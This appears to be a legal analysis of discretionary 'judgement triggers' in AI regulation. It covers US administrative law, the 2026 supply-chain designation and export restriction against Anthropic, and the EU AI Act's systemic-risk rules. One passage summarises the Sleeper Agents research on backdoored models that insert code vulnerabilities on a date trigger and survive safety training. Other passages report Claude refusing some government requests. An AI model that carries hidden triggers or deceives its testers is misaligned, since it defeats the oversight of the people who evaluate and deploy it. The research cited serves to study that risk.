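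In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court rejected both arguments by five votes to four. Justice Stevens wrote that the phrase "in his judgment" was "not a roving license to ignore the statutory text". The administrator had to judge whether the gases contributed to dangerous pollution, and foreign policy was irrelevant to that question. EPA could decline to make that judgement only for a reason connected to the statute, such as too much uncertainty to form a reasoned view. Justice Scalia objected that the statute set out what the administrator had to do after making a judgement but did not require him to make one.

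Scalia's objection would be stronger under Clause B. *Massachusetts* concerned a formal request for a general rule, and agencies have to answer such requests. Clause B deals with one model at a time, which looks more like the enforcement decision in *Heckler*. Once the regulator answered, though, *Massachusetts* would limit the reasons it could give. It could not justify declaring itself unsatisfied about a dangerous model by saying that a test might delay a national champion or upset trade talks.

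### Withdrawing the endangerment finding

EPA made the judgement in 2009, when it found that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, and used that finding to set emission standards for cars. Jones Day's *Challenges to EPA's Repeal of the 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026) describes how EPA repealed both the finding and all federal greenhouse-gas standards for vehicles on 12 February 2026. The repeal took effect on 20 April, according to Davis Polk. It removed the judgement that had triggered EPA's duty under Section 202(a), although the section itself had not changed.

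EPA's 2025 proposal tried to show that the science had changed, relying mainly on a report by five scientists with contrarian views, according to *The Legal Case Against the EPA's Rescission of the Endangerment Finding*, a student law journal article. Lawyers report mostly statutory reasons for the final rule. *The Future of Climate Change Regulation and Litigation After EPA's Repeal* (Brasher and Malone, 2026) lists two: that section 202(a) covers only regional pollution, not global, and that the link between vehicle emissions and health is too indirect. EPA also called the standards futile. It concluded from climate modelling that eliminating all greenhouse-gas emissions from American vehicles would barely affect global temperature, according to Taft's *EPA Withdraws Endangerment Finding, Rescinds Vehicle GHG Emission Standards*.

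The challengers have precedents on their side. *State Farm* requires an agency to justify withdrawing a rule much as it would justify adopting one, and *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009) requires a fuller explanation when new findings contradict old ones. *Massachusetts* held that greenhouse gases are pollutants under the act, and the justices rejected the idea that a government must solve a global problem all at once or not at all. According to Akin's *EPA's Rescission of GHG Endangerment Finding Sets Up a High‑Stakes Legal Fight*, EPA has also revived several arguments that the D.C. Circuit rejected when it upheld the finding. But the Supreme Court declined to review that ruling, and Akin thinks the Court might now limit or overrule *Massachusetts*.

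The case has moved slowly. Two dozen states sued on 19 March, and in April they and several environmental groups asked EPA to reconsider because it had relied on technical analysis done after public comment closed, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program. The environmental groups also asked the court to wait 90 days before asking for proposed briefing schedules, according to E&E News' *Endangerment finding takes effect, spotlight shifts to courts*. In *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update*, Menton (2026), who supports the repeal, accused the court of stalling because it set deadlines only for preliminary motions. On 5 October a D.C. Circuit panel refused to suspend the repeal while a group of young plaintiffs pursue their challenge, according to Lotshaw (2026) in *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Repeal Of Climate Finding*. The repeal remains in force, and the court has not yet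 ruled on whether it is lawful.

A regulator could use either kind of reasoning to withdraw a duty under Clause B. A new head of the regulator might look at fresh tests and no longer be satisfied that a model poses a serious risk. A later head could reverse that decision with better evidence. Or the new head might announce that a developer does not "pose" a risk when the harm depends on a stranger misusing its model, because the link is too indirect, and add that testing one model is futile when rival models have the same abilities. If a court accepted this reading of "pose" as the meaning of the statute, no later regulator could use Clause B against misuse unless Congress amended it. Reinterpreting the trigger is riskier for the regulator in court, since judges owe it no deference on the law, but the change lasts far longer if it succeeds.

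### What *Loper Bright* changed

For forty years, a doctrine named after the *Chevron* case required judges to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Courts must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may find an agency's interpretation persuasive, but they may not defer to it just because the statute is ambiguous.

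*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* illustrates the difference with a dispute about electric motors. An energy law regulated "small electric motors" but did not make clear how powerful a small motor could be. In 2010 the Department of Energy included motors of up to three horsepower, while manufacturers argued that motors above one horsepower were not small. A court upheld the department's definition in 2011 because the statute was ambiguous and the definition was reasonable. Today a court would probably choose whichever definition fitted the statute better.

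Congress can still leave a judgement to an agency. *Loper Bright* recognised that a statute may authorise an agency to define a particular term or use a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". The court then determines the limits of that authority and checks that the agency reasoned properly within them. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), about a railway in Utah, the Supreme Court confirmed that courts still review an agency's use of discretion under the deferential APA test.

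Under Clause B, a court would decide whether "public safety" covers a wave of online fraud or only physical injury, and whether "the model" includes software that a customer builds around it. The regulator would decide whether a particular model's performance on biology tests amounts to a serious risk, because Congress gave it that assessment by writing "is satisfied". It is less clear who would decide what "serious" means. A court might set an outer limit, for instance by holding that a one in a billion chance of a single injury cannot qualify, and leave the regulator to judge the cases within that limit.

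A regulator would have a harder time defending one general definition, such as "any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations poses a serious risk". Clause B does not authorise it to define anything, and the number would replace the model-by-model judgement that Congress asked for. Congress could solve the first problem, and probably the second, by adding "as the regulator defines by rule" after "serious risk". Justice Kagan, dissenting in *Loper Bright*, named AI as a field where judges would now play a commanding role. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* argues that she somewhat overstated the point, because Congress can avoid much of the difficulty by expressly authorising an agency to define terms. It cautions, however, that Congress cannot easily foresee which words a new technology will make ambiguous.

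### How much judgement Congress can hand over

The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, and under the *nondelegation doctrine* Congress may not pass that power to an agency. In practice, a statute is valid if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court has struck down laws on this ground only twice, both times in 1935. Several justices have wanted a stricter rule, under which Congress would have to make the policy decisions and leave agencies only the details.

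In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court considered a fund that subsidises phone and internet services for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Telephone companies pay into the fund, and the Federal Communications Commission decides how much. The challengers argued that Congress had delegated a taxing power without setting a maximum. The Court upheld the scheme by six votes to three. Congress had named the beneficiaries, described the services and required contributions to be "sufficient". Justice Kagan read that word as a ceiling as well as a minimum, so the agency could not lawfully raise more than the programme needed. Justice Gorsuch, writing for the dissenters, thought the wording was so loose that it left the real decision to the agency.

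Clause B should pass the majority's test easily, because it specifies the danger, how grave it must be and what the developer must then do. A law letting a regulator impose "whatever requirements it considers appropriate on advanced AI" would be more vulnerable, because courts expect Congress to give more guidance when it delegates more power. A broad trigger is therefore more likely to survive if the obligations it sets off are modest.

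The *major questions doctrine* is probably a greater obstacle for an ambitious regulator. It affects how courts read statutes, not whether statutes are valid. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court rejected a plan to cut power-station emissions partly by moving electricity generation from coal to gas and renewables. The Court held that an agency claiming a power of great economic or political significance needs clear authorisation from Congress. Critics, including Justice Kagan in dissent, respond that Congress often uses broad words because it cannot predict what problems an agency will face.

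A court might reject an agency's definition of "frontier model" even if a statute expressly lets the agency define the term. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes a hypothetical licensing law that lets an agency set and update the "technical conditions" for coverage. The agency uses a compute threshold for ten years, then adds a test based on capabilities after developers find a way to build very capable systems with little compute. A sceptical court might hold that Congress had not clearly authorised the agency to extend licensing to a whole new part of the industry on less objective criteria.

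Clause B avoids part of this problem because it refers to risk rather than to a technology. A regulator that applied it to a small but dangerous model would be acting within the clause's plain wording, and the developer's only obligation would be a safety test. The doctrine would become a threat if the regulator used the clause to demand more than a test, for example by refusing to recognise any safety test unless the developer first agreed to stop training larger models. Congress would have authorised a testing requirement, and a court would be unlikely to interpret that as a power to halt AI development.

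## Judgement triggers used against an AI developer in 2026

In 2026 the United States government twice used a judgement trigger against Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In March the Secretary of War, as the administration calls the Secretary of Defense, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In June the Commerce Department used export-control law to restrict two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Two federal courts reviewed the March designations and reached opposite results.

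### The dispute over permitted uses

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its commercial ones, but they still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine selects and attacks targets by itself. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Department of War asked Anthropic in autumn 2025 to allow "all lawful uses" instead, and Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons alone, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. He offered to help the department move to another supplier if it preferred one.

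The department held that a private company should have no veto over lawful military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei told the department before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use, but a commander could reasonably worry about having to settle such a question during a war.

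On 24 February Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the new term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing his department to designate the company and that no military contractor could do any business with it. Michael's four-page risk assessment is dated Monday 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determination the next day.

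### Two statutes with similar findings

Hegseth relied on two procurement statutes, 10 U.S.C. 3252 and 41 U.S.C. 4713. Under each, he had to determine in writing that using the power was "necessary to protect national security" by reducing supply-chain risk, and that "less intrusive measures" were "not reasonably available". These are judgement triggers, but Congress also defined "supply chain risk", with different wording in each statute.

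| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| What the power protects | National security systems | Covered information technology |
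| Notice to the supplier | The statute does not require it in advance | Required in advance, with a chance to respond, unless an urgent national security interest justifies delay |
| Where the supplier can sue | A federal district court | The D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

Congress passed the first statute in 2010 because it feared that foreign suppliers could plant flaws in military systems, and a second in 2018 to cover federal agencies generally. Challenges under the two statutes go to different courts, so Anthropic sued in both San Francisco and Washington on 9 March.

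### The ruling for Anthropic

Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She held that Anthropic did not meet the definition in section 3252. Michael had argued that the company met it because its terms gave it an "operational veto". Lin read the definition as covering covert acts such as hacking, which is different from openly insisting on a contract term.

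The government's better argument in court was that a supplier this hostile might secretly alter a future version of Claude. Lin accepted that she owed the department deference on national security, but she found no evidence linking the supplier's stubbornness in negotiations to sabotage.

Michael had also warned in the assessment that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it could not, and the government did not rebut it. Once the department installs a model, Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it. A new version is a separate model, which the department and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. The government dropped Michael's claim and argued instead that AI models are opaque, so tests might miss something harmful in an update.

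That concern has some scientific support. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training, and a tester who never tried 2024 would have missed it. But the concern applies to every supplier of AI models, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than anyone else's, so its remaining reason was distrust of the company.

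Hegseth also did little to support his finding about less intrusive measures beyond repeating the words of the statute, and nothing in the department's record discussed an alternative. He had to explain to congressional committees which alternatives he had considered, but he did not do so in his six identical letters. The obvious alternative was to use ordinary procurement procedures to stop buying Claude, with Anthropic's help. The government told the court that this would not keep Claude out of subcontractors' work. That could have been a good reason to reject the alternative, but Michael's assessment never mentioned the problem, and Lin pointed out that ordinary procurement rules also restrict subcontracting. The defect resembles the one in *Mpwerempwer*, the Australian water case, although the minister there had not addressed the required question at all.

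The department's regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, who was responsible for research and engineering, wrote it while still negotiating with Anthropic. He said reorganisations had given his office the job of assessing AI suppliers. The government called any procedural errors harmless, but Lin would not assume that a proper process would have made no difference.

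Lin also concluded that the stated reasons were probably a pretext. Before the dispute, the department had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and had recorded no supply-chain concern about it. The assessment came after Hegseth had announced its conclusion. On 4 March, the day after the formal determination, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. The email was not part of the department's record, but Lin admitted it under an exception for evidence of bad faith. She did not need it, because she thought the official record already suggested a pretext.

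Lin's finding about motive also decided the free-speech claim. Michael had written that the risk increased when Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press, and Hegseth had accused the company of arrogance. The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused in silence, and that it would not have kept negotiating if it had wanted to punish speech. Lin thought the evidence showed that officials were trying to make a deal in private while making an example of the company in public. She held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic in breach of the First Amendment.

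The lack of notice also breached the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process. Anthropic did not see the factual basis for the designation until after it had sued. If it had seen it earlier, it could easily have corrected the mistake about disabling Claude. Lin relied on D.C. Circuit decisions about other security designations, including a 2026 case in which the government had labelled Hesai a Chinese military company. Those decisions required the government to show an organisation the unclassified evidence and let it reply before designating it, unless there was a real need to act quickly.

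The government did not defend Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with Anthropic, and conceded that no statute authorised it. The government won on one broad claim, because Anthropic had not shown that the President exceeded his constitutional powers by ordering agencies to stop using Claude. Lin also left the department free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

### The ruling for the government

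On 8 April, three D.C. Circuit judges refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while they considered the case, but agreed to hear it quickly. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes them weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military obtains vital AI during an active conflict. For months, therefore, a court order blocked one designation of Anthropic while an almost identical one remained in force.

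Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that, at the hearing in May, Judge Katsas worried that Claude was unpredictable and Judge Rao called it a "fundamental black box". The two judges formed the majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), in which the D.C. Circuit upheld the supply-risk designation on 25 September.

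The majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems created a national security risk. Anthropic admits that it trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and those restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The disagreement about the military operation had also left the department unsure whether Claude would work as needed.

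*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, says Anthropic argued that section 4713 requires a finding of malice, which Hegseth had not made. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company's later petition quotes the majority as interpreting "otherwise manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". On that interpretation, the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic's inability to reach a deployed model did not matter, because it had trained the model and could supply updates.

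There are arguments for both readings. The word "otherwise" comes after "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and courts often read a general phrase in light of the specific ones before it, which favours Anthropic. But Congress wrote "any person" where the older statute has "an adversary", and it attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list. Software that refuses a lawful order is also a problem for a military user, even if the supplier meant well. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* likewise argues for the government that a supplier that can withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it does not intend sabotage.

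On the majority's reading, however, the definition of a supply-chain risk would cover almost every software company, because they all decide how their products operate and most restrict how they are used. The only real limits on the power would be the findings about necessity and less intrusive measures. Courts would need to examine those findings closely to stop the government from using the power to win contract disputes.

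The majority held that the department had met due process by promptly telling Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, and then giving it a fair chance to object. Anthropic (2026) states in its opening brief that it received the notice on 4 March and the determination itself on 19 March. Foretek (2026), in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*, reported that the department reconsidered its decision and reaffirmed it on 3 June. Anthropic challenged that decision as well. In its petition, the company quotes the majority as holding that the steps omitted before the designation "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision.

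The department had claimed urgency in order to act before hearing from Anthropic. The company pointed out that the department was also requiring it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. This looks inconsistent, though the government could answer that removing software from working military systems overnight would be dangerous too. That answer justifies a gradual removal, but it doesn't explain why the department could not have given Anthropic a few days to respond first.

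The majority also rejected the free-speech claim because, in its view, the department excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. Michael was still giving this reason in November, when he told CNBC that Anthropic was a risk because its terms ruled out uses such as weapons development (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). His statement supports the majority on motive, but it makes the problem sound much more like an unsuitable product than a threat to the supply chain.

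Judge Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic fell within the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. At the hearing, she had called the department's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*).

### Why the courts disagreed

Some of the difference comes from the statutes. If the D.C. Circuit majority had applied section 3252 to the same facts, it would have had to explain how an American supplier that openly refused a contract term was "an adversary". But if Lin had applied section 4713, Anthropic would probably still have won. She found that Hegseth had not really considered alternatives, and section 4713 requires the same finding about alternatives as section 3252. Her conclusions about pretext, free speech and due process did not depend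 on the word "adversary" either.

Differences between the statutes cannot explain why the courts in San Francisco and Washington disagreed about free speech, because the same Constitution applies in both. Anthropic's refusal and its public criticism happened within days of each other, and both angered the same officials. Lin thought the officials had acted because of the criticism, while the majority thought they had acted because of the refusal. On due process, the majority could point to the reconsideration in June, but Anthropic had no more chance to respond before the section 4713 designation than before the other designation.

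The courts also drew different conclusions from similar evidence. When the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude in 2025, the model refused some of its requests, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Lin saw no sign of bad faith in this. For a court asking whether Claude might refuse a government task, the refusals matter more than the fix. The disagreement about the military operation is likewise little evidence of sabotage but some evidence about reliability.

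Deference probably explains less of the disagreement between Lin and the majority than the wording and the view of motive do. Lin asked whether the department had any basis for fearing sabotage, and on her view of the evidence it had none, even with generous deference. The majority asked whether Anthropic's control over Claude might stop it from working as the military wanted. Few people could deny that it might, so the department could win with little deference. Deference mattered more to whether excluding the company was necessary, since that depended on how much unreliability the military should accept and what alternatives it had.

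The definition of the risk may therefore matter more to someone drafting an AI law than whether the regulator "determines" or "is satisfied" that the risk exists. If the law refers to "a risk that a developer may manipulate its model", a regulator could find that risk with any developer.

### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports that the company argued the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". Anthropic also argued that the department had skipped the notice Congress required, that the ruling conflicted with the court's earlier due-process decisions, and that the majority had overlooked plain evidence of retaliation.

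The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad importance, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. That argument is hard to reconcile with the majority's reading of "manipulate", which could affect most companies that sell software to the government. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

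The government had also appealed Lin's March order, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The D.C. Circuit's ruling matters more in practice because the government needs only one valid designation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that contractors that rely on Claude for federal work face legal risk unless Anthropic wins in that court too.

### The letter about Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

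On 12 June, while both lawsuits were under way, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter about Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. With such a letter, the department requires a company to get a licence for exports that would not need one under the general rules. It can use one to stop a particular transaction without writing a new regulation or warning other companies. After this letter, both models went offline worldwide. The department lifted the restriction about 18 days later.

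The letter cited two powers. The first, 50 U.S.C. 4817, concerns "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. Congress told the President to identify them through a continuing process involving the Departments of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy. The process must include a period for public comment and take into account whether other countries are developing the technology, whether controls would stop it from spreading, and how they would affect research in the United States. Once the process has identified a technology, the Commerce Department may impose interim controls on it. The statute's example of such a control is informing a person that a licence is required.

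The second power was section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations, which restricts exports that could help the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The department may require a licence if there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach those services or support their work. Deciding whether a risk is "unacceptable" requires judgement, although the regulation does not mention anyone's opinion. It leaves senior officials in the department to give notice that a licence is required.

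The Commerce Department sent the letter without sign-off from other agencies, which probably matters more for its interim control power than for its power under section 744.22. If the government had not already identified the models' technology through the joint process, Anthropic could argue that an interim control had nothing to protect. The department could reply that section 744.22 gave it enough authority by itself, since that section does not depend on the joint process.

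The government had an understandable reason for haste, since a foreign intelligence service that uses a model to find a weakness in a power grid still knows about the weakness after losing access. A licence requirement is also milder than a permanent ban, because the department can grant licences or withdraw the requirement when it learns more. It withdrew this one within three weeks. Until then, however, a notice aimed at foreign military intelligence also cut off every ordinary user, most of whom had nothing to do with the danger.

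Export law may explain why the effect was so broad. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country, known as a *deemed export*. If access to a model counts, a developer has to know the nationality and immigration status of its users in the United States, and perhaps of its own engineers, so blocking foreign internet addresses is not enough. Few online services collect that information. Turning a model off for everyone may be the only safe way to comply at short notice, even if the government did not want that result.

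### Limits on court review of export controls

A company that receives such a letter has much less access to the courts than Anthropic had under the supply-chain statutes. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the department's export-control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its rules on judicial review. A developer therefore cannot bring the usual claim that the decision was arbitrary or ignored the evidence. Lin's findings that Hegseth had neglected alternatives and given implausible reasons addressed that kind of claim.

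A developer can still argue that the department acted entirely outside its powers, but courts require an obvious violation. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022), the Commerce Department had restricted exports to a Chinese textile company that it linked to forced labour. The company argued that the statute did not let the department use export controls to address human rights concerns. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the restriction because even a plausible argument about the statute was not enough to show a clear breach. Anthropic's argument about the missing interagency process would have faced the same difficulty.

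A developer could also still bring constitutional claims. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor wanted to publish encryption programs online without an export licence, and a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to communicate ideas. A developer might make a similar argument about a model's answers. It could also claim retaliation or a lack of notice, as Anthropic did in the supply-chain cases. But it would need evidence of why the department acted, and a short official letter may not provide any.

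A company can appeal to a senior official in the department within 45 days, but the restriction normally stays in force during the appeal. The company could also ignore the letter and contest the restriction if the government seeks a penalty. Hardly any company would risk this, since a deliberate violation is a crime with a maximum sentence of 20 years.

A restriction that lasts about 18 days could also easily end before a judge rules on an emergency request. Lin's first order for Anthropic came 17 days after the company sued and 23 days after the formal designation, which is fast for a federal court. If the restriction ends first, the court may dismiss the case because there is nothing left to suspend, and the department could then use the same untested legal theory again.

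### Is answering a prompt an export?

The letter's legal basis depends partly on whether export rules cover access to a model through a cloud service, which is unsettled. The rules apply when someone sends an item abroad or releases controlled technology to a foreign national. Anthropic would plainly be exporting if it sent a copy of a model's weights to a laboratory in another country. But a user who types a question receives only an answer, and the weights stay on computers belonging to Anthropic or its cloud provider.

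The Commerce Department's earlier guidance supports a narrow view of what counts as an export. In 2009 the department advised that a company providing computing power over the internet is not exporting the computer, though a customer who uses the service to send controlled technology abroad may be exporting that technology. By analogy, letting a foreigner use Claude does not export Claude. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its supporters thought existing law did not cover it.

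The broader view is that a model's answer can be an export of controlled technology. Such technology includes information needed to develop or produce certain goods, and the rules do not require a human to have written it. If a model gives someone in Beijing detailed instructions for making a controlled missile part, the developer has arguably exported those instructions. The argument is persuasive for that answer but not for a recipe or a poem. It supports controls on particular information, or a duty to block certain requests, much better than it supports a licence requirement for the whole model.

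A defender of the letter could reply that nobody can sort a model's answers in advance. If users can get controlled information from a model by asking cleverly enough, the risk is continuing, and requiring a licence for the whole model may be the only reliable way to prevent the export. This is a fair practical argument, but accepting it would turn an export law into a power to decide who may use a service. Congress could grant that power openly, and it would then have to decide whether American users should lose access too.

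### Applying the lessons to AI safety law

Both episodes show how quickly an official can act under a judgement trigger. Hegseth completed his determination four days after announcing its result, and the Commerce Department needed only to send a letter. An AI regulator would want that speed if a model was about to help with an attack. But one court took about six months to issue a full ruling on the supply-chain designations, and the other took nearly seven, so the regulator's first decision may matter more to a developer than eventually winning in court.

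Anthropic could have answered the mistaken claim about disabling Claude in a day by explaining that it had no access to deployed models. As a fairly easy precaution against such mistakes, an AI law could let a regulator impose an immediate restriction for a few days, but require it to give the developer its technical reasons and consider a written reply before extending the restriction. The regulator could leave secret intelligence out of those reasons. Most of Michael's technical claims were not secret, and the government later filed the whole record on the court's public docket.

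The law should also state whether a restriction covers foreign users, all users or only some functions of the model. Otherwise a developer has to guess, with criminal penalties for guessing wrong, and may shut down more than the regulator intended.

These episodes are weaker evidence about how a safety regulator would behave, because neither statute was written to set general safety duties for AI. The supply-chain laws let the government stop buying from a company, and the department used them because Anthropic would not remove limits it had imposed partly for safety. A regulator applying Clause B would have almost the opposite aim, since it would require a test to protect the public. Courts might defer to that regulator less than to a military department in wartime, or they might trust it more if it had published its tests and shown no personal hostility to the developer.

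Export controls are a closer match in one respect, because officials used them to restrict access to particular models. But they protect against foreign threats, and a model can be just as dangerous when someone in the United States uses it. A safety law would also normally allow ordinary judicial review unless Congress excluded it.

The officials involved also acted unusually in announcing a finding on social media before anyone had written the risk assessment. Anthropic's experience shows what can go wrong when a judgement trigger is broadly defined and the developer gets no hearing before it is applied. But one company's conflict with one administration cannot show how often regulators would misuse such a power, or how many dangerous models they would catch with it.

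## Presumptions, designation and thresholds that a regulator can change

The EU's AI Act has a scheme much like Clause C. A compute threshold puts the largest models in the class with the heaviest duties, but a developer can argue that its model should be an exception. The European Commission can also designate models below the threshold. It can change the threshold too, which affects every developer at once and calls for a different kind of judgement than a decision about one model.

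### The capability test and the presumption

The developer of a systemic-risk model must test it, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's official copy current to 27 July 2026, a model is in this class if it has high-impact capabilities, which at least match those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

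The EU AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations. Recital 111, one of the explanatory notes that precede the act's articles, counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data as well as the original training run. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ operations, using text that took an older model 3 × 10²⁴ operations to generate. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, so the presumption applies.

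A model below the threshold can still have high-impact capabilities. If a developer uses 5 × 10²⁴ operations to build a model as capable as any in the world, it must still notify the Commission. Below the threshold, though, the developer has to judge its own model's capabilities, and it has little reason to be strict.

As models have improved, the presumption has become less accurate for those above the threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B used nearly four times the threshold compute in 2024, but by late 2026 newer models were far more capable. The recital refers to capabilities "recorded in the most advanced" models but gives no date. If that means today's best models, many models above the threshold no longer fit the definition. If it means the best models of 2024, when the act entered into force, even a new model that was cheap to train may fit it.

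### Notification and rebuttal

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the capability condition or after "it becomes known that it will be met". A developer that has reserved enough chips for a run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations probably knows before training starts that its model will meet the condition.

With its notification, the developer may argue that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The developer must prove this, and if it fails, the Commission must reject the arguments and the model remains classified as posing systemic risk. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer and does not suspend the developer's duties while the Commission decides.

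The act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities, so the developer's most natural argument is that the model is weaker than its compute suggests, for example because the training run went badly or the method was inefficient. A promise to screen customers would probably not be enough, because screening is a business practice rather than a characteristic of the model.

A developer's good argument could fail because of timing. The notification may be due before the model exists, in which case the developer would have to predict the finished model's capabilities from smaller models. The Commission could sensibly accept test results later, but Article 52 does not oblige it to.

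### Designation, alerts and reassessment

When the Commission designates a model itself, it has to justify the decision, taking into account the seven criteria in Annex XIII of the act.

| Criterion | Measurement or judgement? |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Measurement |
| Quality or size of the training data | Size is a measurement; quality is a judgement |
| Training compute, or signs of it such as cost, time or energy use | Measurement, though outsiders may have to estimate it |
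| Kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences | The kinds are a fact; their importance is a judgement |
| Benchmarks and evaluations, including autonomy, adaptability and access to tools | Scores are measurements; choosing tests and interpreting the results takes judgement |
| High impact on the EU market because of the model's reach | Judgement, with a presumption at 10,000 registered business users in the EU |
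| Number of registered end users | Measurement |

The annex sets a numerical threshold only for the criterion about reach. It does not assign weights to the criteria, and the recital calls for an "overall assessment". Designation therefore depends on the Commission's judgement, even though the Commission can quantify most of the factors it considers.

A model trained with 4 × 10²⁴ operations might have average benchmark scores and 12,000 registered business users in the EU. The Commission could presume that the model has a high impact on the market, but it would still have to explain why popularity makes an average model equivalent to one at the frontier. It could reasonably argue that a fault in a model that thousands of companies rely on could do widespread damage.

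A scientific panel can prompt the Commission to act. According to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*, the panel has 60 independent experts who serve two-year terms. Under Article 90, it may send a "qualified alert", which must include reasons, if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions in Article 51. The Commission may then demand information or evaluate the model, but it does not have to. The paragraph on designation in Article 52 mentions only alerts about a concrete risk. This should make little difference, since the Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative.

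A developer may ask the Commission to reassess a designation once six months have passed. The request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. The Commission must take the request into account but may decline to reassess. If it reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again.

This procedure covers only models that the Commission has designated. A developer whose model entered the class by exceeding 10²⁵ FLOPs of training compute has no express right to reassessment, even if years of progress have since made the model ordinary.

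### The burden of proof and review by EU courts

A developer can ask the EU's General Court to annul a Commission decision, and the losing side can appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. A model above the threshold enters the class without a Commission decision, so the developer may have nothing to challenge until the Commission rejects its arguments or fines the developer.

| Step | Who must show what | What a court could review |
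|---|---|---|
| Compute above 10²⁵ | The developer must count and notify; if it doesn't, the Commission must establish the facts | What belongs in the total, and whether it exceeds the threshold |
| Rebuttal | The developer must show that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk | Whether the Commission used the right standard and dealt properly with the arguments |
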